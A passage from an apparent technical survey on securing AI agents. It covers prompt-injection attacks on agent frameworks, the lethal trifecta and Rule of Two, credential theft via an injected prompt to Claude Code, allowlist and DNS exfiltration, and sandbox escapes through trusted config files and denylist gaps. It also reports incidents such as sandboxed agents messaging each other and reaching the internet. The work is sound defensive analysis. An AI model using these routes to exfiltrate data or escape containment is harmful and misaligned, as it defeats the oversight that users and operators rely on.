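| Sandboxes | NemoClaw confines the whole agent, IronClaw confines some tools, Nanobot has an optional sandbox on Linux, and OpenClaw has none by default |
| Permissions for each program | Limited; IronClaw has four broad permissions |
| Network filtering | NemoClaw filters connections generally, and IronClaw limits the web addresses its tools can contact |
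| Logs that programs cannot alter | Mostly plain files that a malicious skill can overwrite |
| Memory marked as data, which the processor will not run | No reliable equivalent for text in a context window |

Pirch and colleagues then tried 16 attacks on each agent. They restored a clean virtual machine before every run and monitored file and network activity from the machine's kernel, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's account of what it had done. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

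| Successful attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between users or skills, or on the agent's memory (5) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| On the agent's code, settings and stored secrets (5) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| On tools, outside communication and logs (6) | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Total (16) | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

The sandboxes did much of what their designers intended. All five attacks in the second row succeeded against OpenClaw, which had no sandbox, while at most one succeeded against each of the other three agents. But NemoClaw, which had the most complete sandbox, failed every test in the first row. A sandbox around the whole agent protects the computer from the agent but doesn't separate the components the agent has already joined. On all four agents, one user could obtain another user's data, and an attacker could make the agent send messages to people it had no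 reason to contact.

IronClaw's score makes it look somewhat more secure than it is, because four of the attacks did not apply to its smaller set of features. The main tests also used a single open-weight model. Pirch and colleagues repeated them on OpenClaw and IronClaw with other models and concluded that the choice of model made little difference to many of the attacks. It made a large difference on OpenClaw, where only five of the 16 attacks worked with GPT-5.5, but those attacks had not been adapted to the new model. On IronClaw, GPT-5.5 stopped only one of the seven attacks that had worked before. A better model lowers *q* but does not provide the separation that the software lacks.

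All four agents are open-source projects, and three were only a few months old, but commercial products can have similar weaknesses. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* that an attacker who took over one proprietary coding assistant could reach copies of other customers' code.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

If developers can't be sure that a model will ignore injected instructions, they can limit what a successful injection achieves. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, uses "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. An attacker needs all three to steal data, because the untrusted content carries the instructions, the private data is what they take, and the outside communication gets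 it out. If any one is missing, the theft fails even if the model follows the injected instructions.

A single tool can supply all three. A mail tool, for example, lets anyone send the agent text, gives it access to private messages and lets it send replies. Stopping the agent from sending data out is especially hard, because even loading an image from a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. Willison notes that vendors usually respond to reported cases by closing the particular route the attack used. Users who combine tools from different makers have no vendor to do this for them.

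Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not work on its own, and a person or another reliable check must approve its actions. A new session starts with a fresh context window, so any injected text stays in the old one.

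Meta gives examples of agents that drop or restrict each property. A travel assistant reads the web and has the user's private details, so it must ask before booking or paying. A research assistant can browse and send requests to any site, but its browser isn't logged in to any of the user's accounts. A coding agent with access to a company's live systems reads only material from trusted authors. An agent may also change which property it gives up partway through a session. For example, it can search the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal files. It cannot safely reconnect afterward, because by then it may hold both private data and an attacker's instructions.

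Neither rule covers every harmful case.

| Case | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text makes the agent send out private data | Covered | Covered |
| Injected text makes the agent delete or alter important files | Not covered, as no data leaves | Covered if the files count as sensitive |
| Injected text makes the agent give its user a false answer | Not covered | Not covered |
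| Text saved in one session steers the agent in a later one | Covered if the agent has all three properties overall | Missed if each session is judged alone |
| The user pastes in a prompt that an attacker wrote | Covered only if the prompt counts as untrusted | Covered only if the prompt counts as untrustworthy |
| The model makes a damaging mistake without any attacker | Not covered | Not covered |

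Willison welcomed the Rule of Two because it covers destructive changes as well as theft. But he objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrustworthy input and the power to change things as "safe", when an agent with both can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the rule's second property includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's defence works only if developers correctly identify which systems are sensitive.

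False answers may deserve more attention than they get. Meta counts misinformation in an agent's response among the less serious results of prompt injection. Suppose an agent can only read invoices and report to its user. If one invoice makes it report the wrong bank account, the user may send the money there, making a payment that the agent could not make itself. This can happen even though the agent has kept to the Rule of Two.

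Many agents save notes for later sessions, and Anthropic warns that an injection stored in these notes loads again each time the agent starts. An agent could read a web page in one session, save a note about it, and open private files in the next session with that note in its context. Each session might satisfy the rule on its own, but together they have all three properties. Two agents that share a folder can produce the same result.

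Meta says its rule supplements least privilege and warns that a user may approve a dangerous action without reading it. Willison still considers the rule the best practical advice available while there is no reliable defence against prompt injection.

### Agents built into the operating system

Users can choose not to connect a separate assistant to their messages, but they have less control over an agent that comes with the operating system, and an app's developer may have none. Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, and Udbhav Tiwari, its vice president for strategy and global affairs, criticised such agents in a talk summarised in CCC's *AI Agent, AI Spy* (2025).

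Signal encrypts messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them, but the app has to decrypt each message to display it. Signal then relies on the operating system to keep other programs out. Whittaker and Tiwari compare this separation between system and app to the blood-brain barrier. They argue that if an agent in the operating system records the screen, it obtains the decrypted message, however well Signal has written its own code.

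Every app's trusted computing base has always included the operating system. An agent adds a component that takes instructions from the text it reads. No one can give this component the complete analysis and testing that Anderson required.

Whittaker and Tiwari's main example was Recall, a Windows feature that takes a picture of the screen every few seconds, extracts the text and stores it in a searchable database. Microsoft announced Recall in 2024 and delayed its release after security researchers objected. According to Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup*, a transcript of the talk, Microsoft then made the feature optional, required users to identify themselves through Windows Hello, and put the database behind a protected area of memory. Tiwari acknowledged that these changes make the data almost impossible to reach on an encrypted computer that is switched off, but argued that malware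 running after the user logs in could still extract it easily.

Microsoft's changes help most against a thief with a stolen laptop and less against malware. They don't protect against an attacker who steers a program that is allowed to search the database, because that program makes its requests through the proper route.

Signal responded by blocking Windows from capturing its window, using the same feature that streaming services use to stop viewers from recording films. This also prevented users from sharing the window in video calls and made Signal harder to use with screen-reading software. Tiwari compared the fix to a bandage on a bullet wound, since a later Windows update could undo it.

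In November 2026, *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* (Whittaker, 2026) announced similar protection against the agents built into Apple's and Google's phone systems, naming Onscreen Awareness, part of Apple's Siri AI, and Google's Gemini Intelligence. Signal now blocks screenshots on iOS 27, and on Android when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called this a useful new barrier and approved of Signal turning it on by default.

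Users can turn the screenshot block off, and one unprotected phone can expose the whole conversation. Smalley (2026), in *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems*, quotes Signal's warning that captured data puts every participant at risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Signal Restricts Screenshots to Block OS AI Agents* (2026), Whittaker acknowledged that the block also does not stop an agent from reading content through the device's file system.

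Google's warning about giving rival assistants deep access to Android applies to its own Gemini too. A common precaution is to run the model on the device instead of on a company's servers. This limits who receives the data, although Whittaker said in the talk that the most capable models were still too large to run there. An attacker who steers a model on the device can still use every app and account that the model can.

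Meta takes a narrower approach in its messaging apps. *AI agents are an 'existential threat' to secure messaging* (Nolan, 2025) reports Meta's statement that its assistant is active only when a user chooses to use it and cannot read messages unless someone sends them to it. This resembles Chromium's file picker, where choosing a file also gives permission to read it. If the assistant follows an instruction injected into one message, it can then draw only on the messages the user has shared with it. The assistant is also less useful, because it can't search old conversations for an address or notice an appointment on its own.

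Whittaker thinks the more ambitious products can't avoid broad access. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had predicted that Copilot would do people's Christmas shopping by following their family group chats. According to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*, she said this would require, among other things, a credit card, a browser, Signal, a calendar, a home address and the ability to message relatives. She called such access "a kind of a backdoor". It is as broad as a backdoor's, and although users may grant it knowingly and the company may never misuse it, those differences matter little if an attacker can steer the agent.

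Two cases in the talk support this part of the argument. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, let a malicious email make the assistant send out private data even if the user never opened the message. Researchers also built a demonstration worm, Morris II, whose text made an email assistant carry out an instruction and pass the same text on to other people's assistants. A compromise can then spread beyond one person's apps to everyone whose agent reads that person's mail. These cases show that such attacks can work, but not how often criminals use them, and neither involved Signal messages.

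Whittaker and Tiwari made four demands:

- developers should be able to mark an app as sensitive, which would keep agents out by default
- users should be able to allow or refuse access for each app separately
- companies should explain clearly what data their agents read and how they use it
- the law should protect researchers who look for flaws

The first two would remove arrows from the graph, and the other two would help people find out which ones exist. Whittaker conceded that none of this solves the underlying problem. An agent limited to email is safer, but it is no longer the general-purpose assistant that companies advertise.

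### Browser and phone agents

A browser agent reads pages and clicks or types as its user would, often while logged in to the user's accounts. The same-origin policy stops a script on one site from reading another site's pages, but it doesn't restrict an agent that operates the browser as the user does. The agent can read a message on a shopping site, open the user's mail, and copy text from an email into a form on the shopping site. The browser treats each step as an ordinary action by the user. Site Isolation still keeps the two pages in separate processes, but the data passes between them through the agent's context window.

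Agents built for other work can gain the same ability by using a browser as a tool. Willison (2025), in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, described how researchers used a malicious web page to make Google's Antigravity coding tool collect passwords and code from the developer's project and send them out through its built-in browser.

When OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October 2025, its head of security, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an unsolved problem and described some of the browser's defenses. In "logged out mode", the agent, like Meta's research assistant, has no access to the user's accounts. OpenAI recommended "logged in mode" only for narrow tasks on very trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart, and advised against broad requests to review email and do whatever was needed. On sensitive sites, a "watch mode" was supposed to pause the agent whenever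 the user switched to another tab.

Willison approved of logged out mode, which keeps the agent out of the user's accounts even if the model is fooled. He was less impressed by watch mode, which is meant to pause the agent on sensitive sites when the user switches away. When he tried it on GitHub and a banking site, the agent kept working after he switched to another application. His test was too brief to show how often watch mode fails, but it shows the difficulty of relying on software to recognise sensitive sites. Even if watch mode works, the user has to notice a harmful action in time to stop it.

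A phone agent that operates apps through the screen bypasses the separation between them in the same way. Each app has its own container, but the agent can read from one app and type into another. ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant, released in December 2025, worked like this, and WeChat and other large Chinese apps soon blocked it.

An app's developer has a security reason to block AI agents. The app cannot easily distinguish an agent carrying out its owner's wishes from one that an attacker has steered, because their taps look alike. The developer may also want people to keep seeing the app's advertisements or to use its own assistant. Boulos (2025) argues that platforms block AI agents arbitrarily, and that this harms personal liberty as well as consumer choice, since agents could counterbalance the platforms' power.

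App developers and users both have a reasonable claim to decide whether an agent may access an app. When Signal blocks an agent, it protects people in a conversation who never agreed to the agent's presence, whereas a shopping app that blocks its customer's agent mostly limits how that customer can shop. Both blocks reduce what the agent can access, so their effect on security is little help in judging whether they are fair.

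### Credentials and access tokens

An agent needs a credential to use an online service. This is often an access token, a piece of text that the service accepts as proof that a program may act for a user. Most services accept a token from anyone who presents it, so a thief can use a stolen token from another computer, outside the agent's sandbox.

A company that holds tokens for many customers links their otherwise separate systems. In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, Salesloft's customer chat tool, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of organisations. Those organisations had connected Drift to Salesforce so that the two could exchange customer records. Salesforce accepted the stolen tokens, so the attackers did not need to break into Salesforce or steer a language model.

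An attacker can also get an agent to give away its user's credentials. Anthropic describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee what looked like a routine request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

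The 96% success rate applies only to this attack and not to similar ones, because all 25 runs used the same prompt, which had already succeeded once. The attack worked because Anthropic's defences in the model look for actions that the user did not intend, and here the instructions came from the user. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

Anthropic concluded that only limits outside the model could have stopped the theft. A file rule could have kept the agent from reading the credentials, and a network limit could have blocked the outgoing request. But by default, Claude Code's sandbox leaves most files readable and asks the user to approve new hosts. An employee already fooled by the email might have approved the connection too.

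After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the prompt in their internal chat to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. The staff added a distinctive marker to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

A safer arrangement keeps the main credential away from the agent and gives it a weaker token for each job. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, leaves the user's credentials in the computer's password store. Its virtual machine receives a single-session token with reduced rights, which Anthropic can cancel without logging the user out elsewhere.

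Narrower rights limit what a thief can reach with a stolen token. A token for reading one calendar can't be used to send mail or open a tax return. If the token also expires sooner, the thief has less time to use it. Assuming theft is equally likely at any point in a token's life, a stolen token has on average half its life left, which is 45 days for a 90-day token and 30 minutes for a one-hour token.

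Short-lived tokens help most when an attacker finds an old one in a log, a backup or a stolen database. They help less against an automated attack, which can copy a great deal of data in half an hour. They also fail if the agent holds a longer-lived credential that can be used to request new tokens, since the attacker can take that instead. An attacker who controls the agent during a session doesn't need to steal the token, because the agent will use it for them.

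Even an agent with narrow permissions can take an inappropriate action. An assistant that answers email needs permission to send it, and the mail service will accept the same token whether the assistant is replying to the user's cousin or sending the user's tax return to a stranger. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions its holder is authorised to take. It advises security teams to check whom an agent is acting for and whether its task stays within the permitted bounds.

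## Permitted routes out of a sandbox

A compromise can spread without a stolen credential or a flaw in the sandbox. Suppose the photo viewer's policy lets it send pictures to a printing service, share an update service with other programs, and save files in the Photos folder. An attacker who controls the viewer can try to spread the compromise through each of these routes, and the sandbox will correctly allow every request.

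### Approved network destinations

The most common form of egress control is an allowlist, a list of the only hosts a program may contact. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes how the cloud company Vercel applies one to its sandboxes. A firewall outside the virtual machine intercepts each outgoing connection. The traffic is usually encrypted, but the host's name is readable at the start of an encrypted web connection. The firewall compares this name with the allowlist and checks the numerical address against a list of address ranges. It then normally passes the data through without decrypting it, so it cannot inspect the program's requests to the host.

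Anthropic's Claude Cowork had the same gap when it came out in January 2026. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) explains that Cowork could contact only certain hosts, a restriction meant to keep injected instructions from sending data out. One of those hosts was Anthropic's programming interface, which Cowork needs to work. Two days after the release, the security company PromptArmor showed, in a report with the same title, that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because the address was approved. PromptArmor called the underlying flaw known but unresolved, whereas Anthropic lists the case among the risks it had missed.

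Anthropic now considers each allowlist entry a "capability grant", because allowing a host allows every function the host offers. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, and when it approved its own interface, it also approved uploads to any Anthropic account.

Realistic allowlists contain many such grants. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under restrictive policies, allows 205 domains even at its "high" security level, and some entries cover any number of subdomains. Suppose each entry independently had a 1% chance of offering a way to send data to a stranger's account. The probability that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁵, or about 87%.

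Anthropic fixed Cowork with a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes requests to Anthropic's interface only if they carry the session's own token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. The token check has to happen in the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from those of any other customer.

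Anthropic could write this rule easily because it issues the tokens itself. Vercel's firewall can do something similar for other companies' services. Like Claude Code's proxy, it keeps the real credential outside the sandbox and adds it to outgoing requests. It also replaces any credential already in the request, which should overwrite an attacker's key. Such a system must still control where it sends credentials. According to Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, a flaw in Docker's sandboxes let an add-on that the user had approved once send the user's real key to an attacker. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0.

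An attacker can also leak data through the owner's account, for example by posting it on a public page. Preventing this requires rules about what a program may do at each host. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes a proxy that checks the host, path and method of every request inside each encrypted connection. The path identifies a page or function, and the method shows roughly whether the program is fetching or sending data. In the paper's machine learning tasks, agents may download models from Hugging Face but not datasets. A proxy that checked only host names could not enforce this rule if both came from the same host.

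To check requests this closely, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base for everything the program sends. Vercel's firewall therefore decrypts only the traffic to hosts whose rules require it. Even if the proxy allows only downloads, a program can leak data by putting it in the address it requests, but the attacker would need some way to see the requests that the approved host receives.

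Permissions can also be temporary. A coding agent may need a package registry, a public store of software libraries, only while someone sets up its sandbox. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* can switch to a stricter policy before the agent runs its first command. It closes every connection opened under the old policy before it reports that the new one is in force. If it left them open, the agent could keep using access that the new policy forbids. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same danger in remembering the result of an earlier check.

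*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes that an agent start with no network access and receive revocable capabilities for each task. These would specify the destination, the type of data the agent may share and the purpose. The paper leaves open how detailed the capabilities should be. A proxy can read the destination from a request, but it can't easily determine whether a paragraph of text contains private information or why the agent is sending it.

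An approved host can also pass data on to one that the owner never approved. In October 2026, the security startup AIR disclosed such a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*. The flaw, which involved how servers validate digital certificates, let a program in the sandbox make an approved server relay data to an attacker's server. The sandbox never contacted the attacker's server directly, so its own traffic looked normal. In Miller's terms, the program had permission to contact only the approved server but authority to send data beyond it.

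AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out. According to AIR, Vercel said it needed time and did not yet know how to fix the problem. Vercel had not commented when Smalley's article appeared.

### Name lookups

A network with no route to the internet may still let programs look up internet names. To find a host's numerical address, a program sends the host's name to a name server. If that server doesn't have the answer, it queries other servers, eventually including one run by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive text that a confined program includes in the name it looks up. The program never connects to the attacker's server, so a rule that covers only direct connections doesn't stop the leak.

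*DNS Exfiltration From an Air-Gapped VPC* (Mikhalev, 2026) demonstrated that DNS lookups can carry data out of a private cloud network with no internet gateway and no public address. Programs there could still look up example.com until a filter on the name server refused the request. *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) reported the same kind of leak from the sandbox of AgentCore, Amazon's service for running AI agents.

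The remedy is to apply the allowlist to lookups as well as connections, as Vercel's firewall does. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for running agents on a cluster of computers, blocks all of an agent's outgoing traffic except to the cluster's name server, the gateway to its tools and a short list of outside hosts, typically just the model service. This design closes the lookup route only if the name server also refuses to look up names the agent doesn't need.

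### Shared services

Programs in separate sandboxes often depend on the same supporting service, such as a package store, a cache or a log. In July 2026, a package service open to many of OpenAI's test sandboxes connected them to each other and to the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The sandboxes shared a credential that let agents write to the service, so at first agents could leave messages for one another without exploiting any flaw. To reach the internet, they had to exploit flaws in the service, which had its own internet access for downloading packages.

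The incident supports two design rules. Sandboxes meant to stay separate should not share a service they can write to, and an intermediary should not have wider access than the programs it serves.

The model of ten components shows how much the first rule matters. A service added to the model has the same 2% yearly chance of compromise as each component and no value of its own. If all ten components can write to it, a cautious analyst has to assume that an attacker in any one of them can reach the rest.

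| Arrangement | Expected yearly loss | Most that one compromise exposes |
|---|---|---|
| No service | 2 | 10 |
| One service that all ten can write to | 22 | 100 |
| One service that all ten can only read | 4 | 100 |
| A separate service for each component | 4 | 10 |

The read-only service has a much lower expected loss than the writable one because a compromise can spread from the service to its clients but not from a client to the service. Separate services have the same expected loss as the shared read-only one, but an attacker has to break into each one to reach everything. This advantage shrinks if the services all run the same faulty code.

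Sandboxes can unintentionally share something writable, such as a disk. Outside researchers found that containers on Cloudflare's platform could expose data that earlier workloads had left on disk (Cloudflare, 2026, *How Cloudflare addressed a cross-tenant data exposure vulnerability in Containers*). Data could therefore pass from one customer's sandbox to another's even if the two never ran at the same time. A host can prevent this by erasing storage before reassigning it, or by ensuring that a new workload can read only what it has written itself.

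The rule about intermediaries is harder to follow, because they usually exist to do something their clients can't. A package service needs the internet to obtain packages, but not at the moment an agent asks for one. An organisation can therefore have one program fetch approved packages in advance and another, with no outside connection, hand them out. OpenHands' *Agent Sandboxing* recommends a private store of this kind, holding only the packages the work requires, and no outbound route for the agent, even through a proxy. The agent then can't install a package nobody foresaw needing, so someone has to keep the store up to date.

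Some brokers, such as a proxy that contacts a live web service, need wider access. OpenSSH's monitor is a good model for these because it permits only a short list of requests.

OpenAI has since changed its own systems along these lines. It now bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, except for a cached service for workflows that need web content. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services these workloads can still use. It has also put separate network limits around each sandbox and around the wider cluster, so that an attacker who takes over a supporting service does not automatically gain a way out. This is OpenAI's own account, and some of the changes were still in progress in August 2026.

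Mistakes can also open a route out. A misconfigured sandbox let one of Meta's internal models reach the internet, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Testing the sandbox before each use can catch such errors. *Permission Denied* runs three kinds of check before its agents start. The first confirms that forbidden operations fail. The second tries to get around the restrictions, for example from a child process. The third confirms that permitted operations still work, because a sandbox that blocks everything would pass the first two.

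### Covert channels

Even without a common service, programs on the same machine share its processor, memory and disk, so they can signal to each other through covert channels such as the slowdowns Lampson described. Designers can't be sure of finding every channel, so they often try to limit how fast these channels can carry data.

The time needed to leak data is its size divided by the channel's rate. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key leaks in 256 seconds.

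| Data | Size in bits | At one bit a second | At one bit a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 4 hours 16 minutes |
| Page of text (2,000 characters) | 16,000 | 4 hours 27 minutes | 11 days |
| Photo (3 megabytes) | 24,000,000 | 278 days | 46 years |

A limit that in practice protects the user's photo collection may therefore do little to protect a password or a key. An attacker who obtains a key may not need a covert channel for anything else, because the key could open an encrypted backup of the same photos outside the sandbox.

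Real channels are noisy, since other programs also use the processor. If noise flips each bit with probability *e*, the most data the channel can reliably carry per bit sent is

capacity = 1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂ (1 − *e*)

If one bit in ten is wrong, the capacity is about 0.53, so the key takes at least 8 minutes to leak. If one in four is wrong, it takes about 23 minutes. Adding noise slows attackers, but a sandbox that runs all day still gives them more than enough time to leak the key.

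Changing keys frequently makes the limit more useful. If a secret of 256 random bits expires after an hour, the channel has to carry at least one bit every 14 seconds to leak all of it before it expires. But ten compromised sandboxes that hold the same secret could each leak a tenth of it, and an attacker who has most of the bits may be able to guess the rest. Keeping the secret out of the sandbox, as Vercel's firewall does with credentials, avoids the problem however fast the channel is.

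Name lookups are a much faster channel than processor timing. A name can be about 250 characters long, so one lookup can carry the whole key. Designers should close obvious routes like this one before they worry about timing.

### Files that other programs trust

Besides Claude Code's own settings, other files in a project folder can start programs outside the sandbox. Code editors read task definitions from such files, and Git reads its settings from them. If a confined agent writes one of these files, the editor or Git may later run the programs named in it with the user's full rights.

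*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven findings of this general kind in four coding tools. All three authors work for Pillar Security, which sells products for monitoring such tools. In almost every case, the agent could escape without breaking the sandbox, by writing something that a trusted program outside would later run, load or treat as safe. The paper sorts the failures into four classes.

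| Class of failure | Products | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| A sandbox policy that lists forbidden actions and misses some | Google's Antigravity | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Project settings that make other programs run code | Cursor (three findings), Antigravity | Cursor's three fixed; Google again lowered the severity |
| Commands approved by name, whatever their options | OpenAI's Codex | Patched, with a bounty for a high-severity flaw |
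| Privileged background services that the agent can contact | Codex, Cursor, Google's Gemini CLI | Fixed |

The first class results from allowing everything by default. Antigravity's sandbox on the Mac blocked a list of actions, but the list left out other macOS features that can start a program outside the sandbox. In the third class, Codex let one Git command run without approval because the command's name suggested that it only displays information, although some of its options do more. The fourth class includes the gap that Docker's background service opens in Claude Code's sandbox.

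Google and Pillar disagree about how much the Antigravity findings matter. Google called both reports valid and of exceptional quality but judged the flaws difficult to exploit. For one of them, it said an attacker would have to deceive the user or get the user to trust a project containing hidden instructions. Cohen and colleagues consider this routine, because coding agents regularly read documentation, dependencies and web pages written by strangers. They list no patch for either finding in their summary of vendor responses.

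Google's argument is about the likelihood of an attack, not the attacker's gain. Likelihood should count, since expected loss depends on both. But developers often download unfamiliar projects, and in Anthropic's phishing exercise an employee ran a stranger's prompt after one plausible email. OpenAI's higher rating for the Codex finding shows that vendors can treat an escape of this general type as serious, though it doesn't directly contradict Google's position because it concerned a different flaw in a different product.

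Pillar benefits if companies worry about these flaws, but the vendors' patches confirm that most of them were real. There is also independent evidence that coding agents have exploitable boundaries. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, which added a category for coding agents in 2026. Entries had to cross a security boundary during normal use, so persuading a model to produce forbidden text was not enough. Contestants demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, though the vendors already knew about several of those in Claude Code and Codex.

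Cohen and colleagues recommend denying access by default and asking the user before an agent creates or changes a file that can start a program. Where possible, they would also run the programs that read such files under the agent's restrictions. This last measure addresses the cause more directly, since a setting that a confined agent writes would then start only a confined program. But it is awkward, because the editor and its extensions come from many developers and often need more access than the agent.

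A simpler measure is to make known settings files read-only, as Claude Code and Codex do for some of them. One of the Cursor findings shows how protection based on file names can fail. Cursor's rules protected Git's data in its usual location, but Git can also keep that data in a folder with another name. Blocking changes to settings files can also interfere with legitimate work, since a developer may want the agent to set up the project's tests or build tasks. Cohen and colleagues also recommend recording which files the agent wrote, so that other programs can handle those files more cautiously.

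### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

A project's settings can also do harm before the agent has written anything. When developers first open a project in Claude Code, they are asked whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code acted on a project's contents before the developer had answered. In the most direct case, it read the project's settings during start-up, and a setting written by an attacker could make it run a program. The developer might have downloaded the project only to review someone's proposed changes.

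Rashidi checked two flaws in this part of Claude Code against the US government's vulnerability database. One let a project's code run before the user accepted the trust prompt. It has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and affected versions before 1.0.111. The other could leak data, including the user's Anthropic API keys, before the user confirmed that they trusted the project. It has a score of 7.5, and Anthropic patched it in version 2.0.65.

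Each time, Anthropic's fix was to read or act on the project's settings only after the user accepted the prompt. The company advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration as cautiously as a request from the internet. The fix restores the user's choice, but a user who trusts a malicious folder will still load its settings.

### Lists of forbidden commands

Many users try to restrict a coding agent by giving its software a list of commands to refuse. To protect a project's password file, for instance, a developer might block the six or so commands that people normally use to display a file. But many other Linux commands can also display a file, including some meant mainly for copying or comparing files.

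*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) measured how often such lists, called denylists, leave gaps. The study collected 1,709 denylists, containing 13,332 rules in total, from GitHub projects that use the coding agents Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. It examined seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership.

Their tool, ShellSieve, goes through the commands on a standard Linux system. For each one, a language model reads the documentation and proposes ways to perform any of the seven operations with that command alone. ShellSieve then runs each proposal in a sandbox to check whether it works. To test reading, for example, it puts a marker in a file and checks whether the marker appears in the command's output. If a proposal fails, the model gets the error message and up to five chances to correct the proposal. ShellSieve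 applies the same procedure to the commands on each denylist to infer which operations the list's author wanted to prevent.

Chen and Lin call a denylist fragile for an operation if it blocks at least one command that performs the operation but misses another. Across seven file operations, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists that targeted each operation were fragile for it. In a survey, Rashidi describes these rates as varying by class of bypass, but Chen and Lin calculated one rate for each file operation.

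Adding the missing commands would take a lot of work. A list that blocks some ways of reading a file would need an average of 217 more commands to block every way ShellSieve found. The average was 97 for writing, 54 for deleting and 3 for changing permissions. Once the list was complete, its maintainer would also have to update it whenever new software added commands to the machine.

The study tested three explanations for the gaps. For most operations, less popular commands were more likely to get past a list, which suggests that list authors had not thought of them. Commands that can perform several operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that perform only one. List authors may deliberately leave these commands off because they are useful for legitimate work. The evidence did not support the third explanation, that the missed commands have hidden abilities.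 Of the commands whose short, public help page mentioned the operation, 40.1% were bypasses, compared with 5.7% of the rest.

Professional developers also miss commands that can run arbitrary code. Claude Code's automatic mode has a built-in list of such commands and always sends them to a second model for review. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a standard text-processing tool that can also start other programs, and they reported the omission to Anthropic.

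The rates are probably too low, because the language model may have missed some bypasses. ShellSieve executed every bypass it counted, so few of them should be false alarms. But about 95% of the lists came from projects with fewer than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and their developers may have put little thought into some of them. The study covers only file operations, so it doesn't show how well denylists prevent an agent from sending data over the network.

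A command that a denylist misses doesn't always run. If no other rule allows it, the agent's software normally asks the user or a second model whether to run it. Chen and Lin consider this a weak safeguard because users approve about 93% of requests. But most requests are presumably harmless, so that figure doesn't show how often users would approve a dangerous one.

A sandbox rule that protects the password file itself does not have these gaps, because every command must go through the kernel to open the file.

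## Keeping enforcement out of the confined program's reach

A kernel rule protects a file only while the attacker does not control the kernel. A useful test of any sandbox is therefore which protections would still work if the confined program took over the operating system it runs on. A program in a container runs on the host's operating system, so nothing on the machine would be safe. In a virtual machine, an attacker who controls the guest kernel can switch off every filter, access rule and firewall inside, but cannot reach the tax return on the host's disk, and a proxy on the host still checks the photo viewer's connections.

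Anthropic applied this test to Claude Cowork, whose virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms. Two work outside the guest kernel and would survive a takeover of the guest. The other four depend on the guest kernel, and Anthropic kept them minimal because the outer layers provide the rest of the protection. The proxy that rejects requests carrying an attacker's key also runs inside the virtual machine. An attacker with full control of the guest could presumably bypass it, and a check of the address alone would then let the upload through. A proxy on the host could make the same check more safely, since the host can also identify which traffic comes from the virtual machine.

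### Evidence that models can break out

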